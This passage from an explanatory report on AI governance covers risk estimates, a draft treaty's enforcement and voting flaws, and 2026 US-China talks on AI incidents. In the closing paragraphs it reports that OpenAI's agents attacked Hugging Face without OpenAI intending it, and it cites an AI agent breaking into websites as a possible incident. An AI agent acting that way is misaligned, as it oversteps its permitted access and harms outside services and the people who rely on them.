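Assadi gives a simple way to estimate the risk that competition decides the future. If that happens whenever all three of these routes fail, the risk is at least the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, times the chance that the third fails given that both have. If each route has a 60% chance of success even when the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all three fail is about 6%. At 30% each, it is about 34%. Assadi does not endorse any particular numbers,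 and these leave out the chance that humanity dies out first.

### Who would control the enforcer

A body strong enough to stop every reckless developer could also use its power for other purposes. Assadi draws on the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a worldwide dictatorship could last much longer than earlier ones. Its citizens would have no freer country to compare it with, and its rulers could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Assadi therefore thinks cooperation between countries may be a better aim than a world government.

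Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse parts of their draft, since it concentrates AI chips in known places and tracks researchers. They argue that the race is more dangerous because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence with very little public oversight. They would limit abuse by involving several countries, keeping enforcers' powers narrow and making enforcement more transparent.

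The draft's voting rules fall short of that aim. If the United States and China were the only council members, they could amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. The council would review each attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so it could not condemn either country against that country's will. Countries outside the treaty would find it very hard to buy AI chips. The treaty is meant to prevent extinction, but the two powers could therefore also use it to keep everyone else behind.

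A larger council would help, and so would a rule that a country cannot vote on its own conduct. But Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that it could act quickly, and the United States and China might refuse to join a treaty that let other countries overrule them.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China are still far from any such treaty. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, their governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the talks would take place by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where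 China's State Council writes "AI".

The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to tell the other, as the Greek trade publication InfoCom noted. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. New York's 72-hour rule is a start, but those reports go to the state, and the federal government would need its own system.

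Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told a panel that the summit's limited results might be close to the most the United States and China can achieve for now. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits that would preserve the American lead.

By 11 November, the plans had become slightly more specific. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. He also said either side could use the channel to warn the other promptly about serious incidents.

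Talks and a hotline do not limit how much computing anyone uses, and neither the United States nor China has agreed to inspections. Still, Scher and colleagues include hotlines and shared testing standards among the steps governments could take immediately. A hotline could be valuable even without a treaty. OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI intending it. If American AI agents did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the accident for sabotage and retaliate before Washington could explain.
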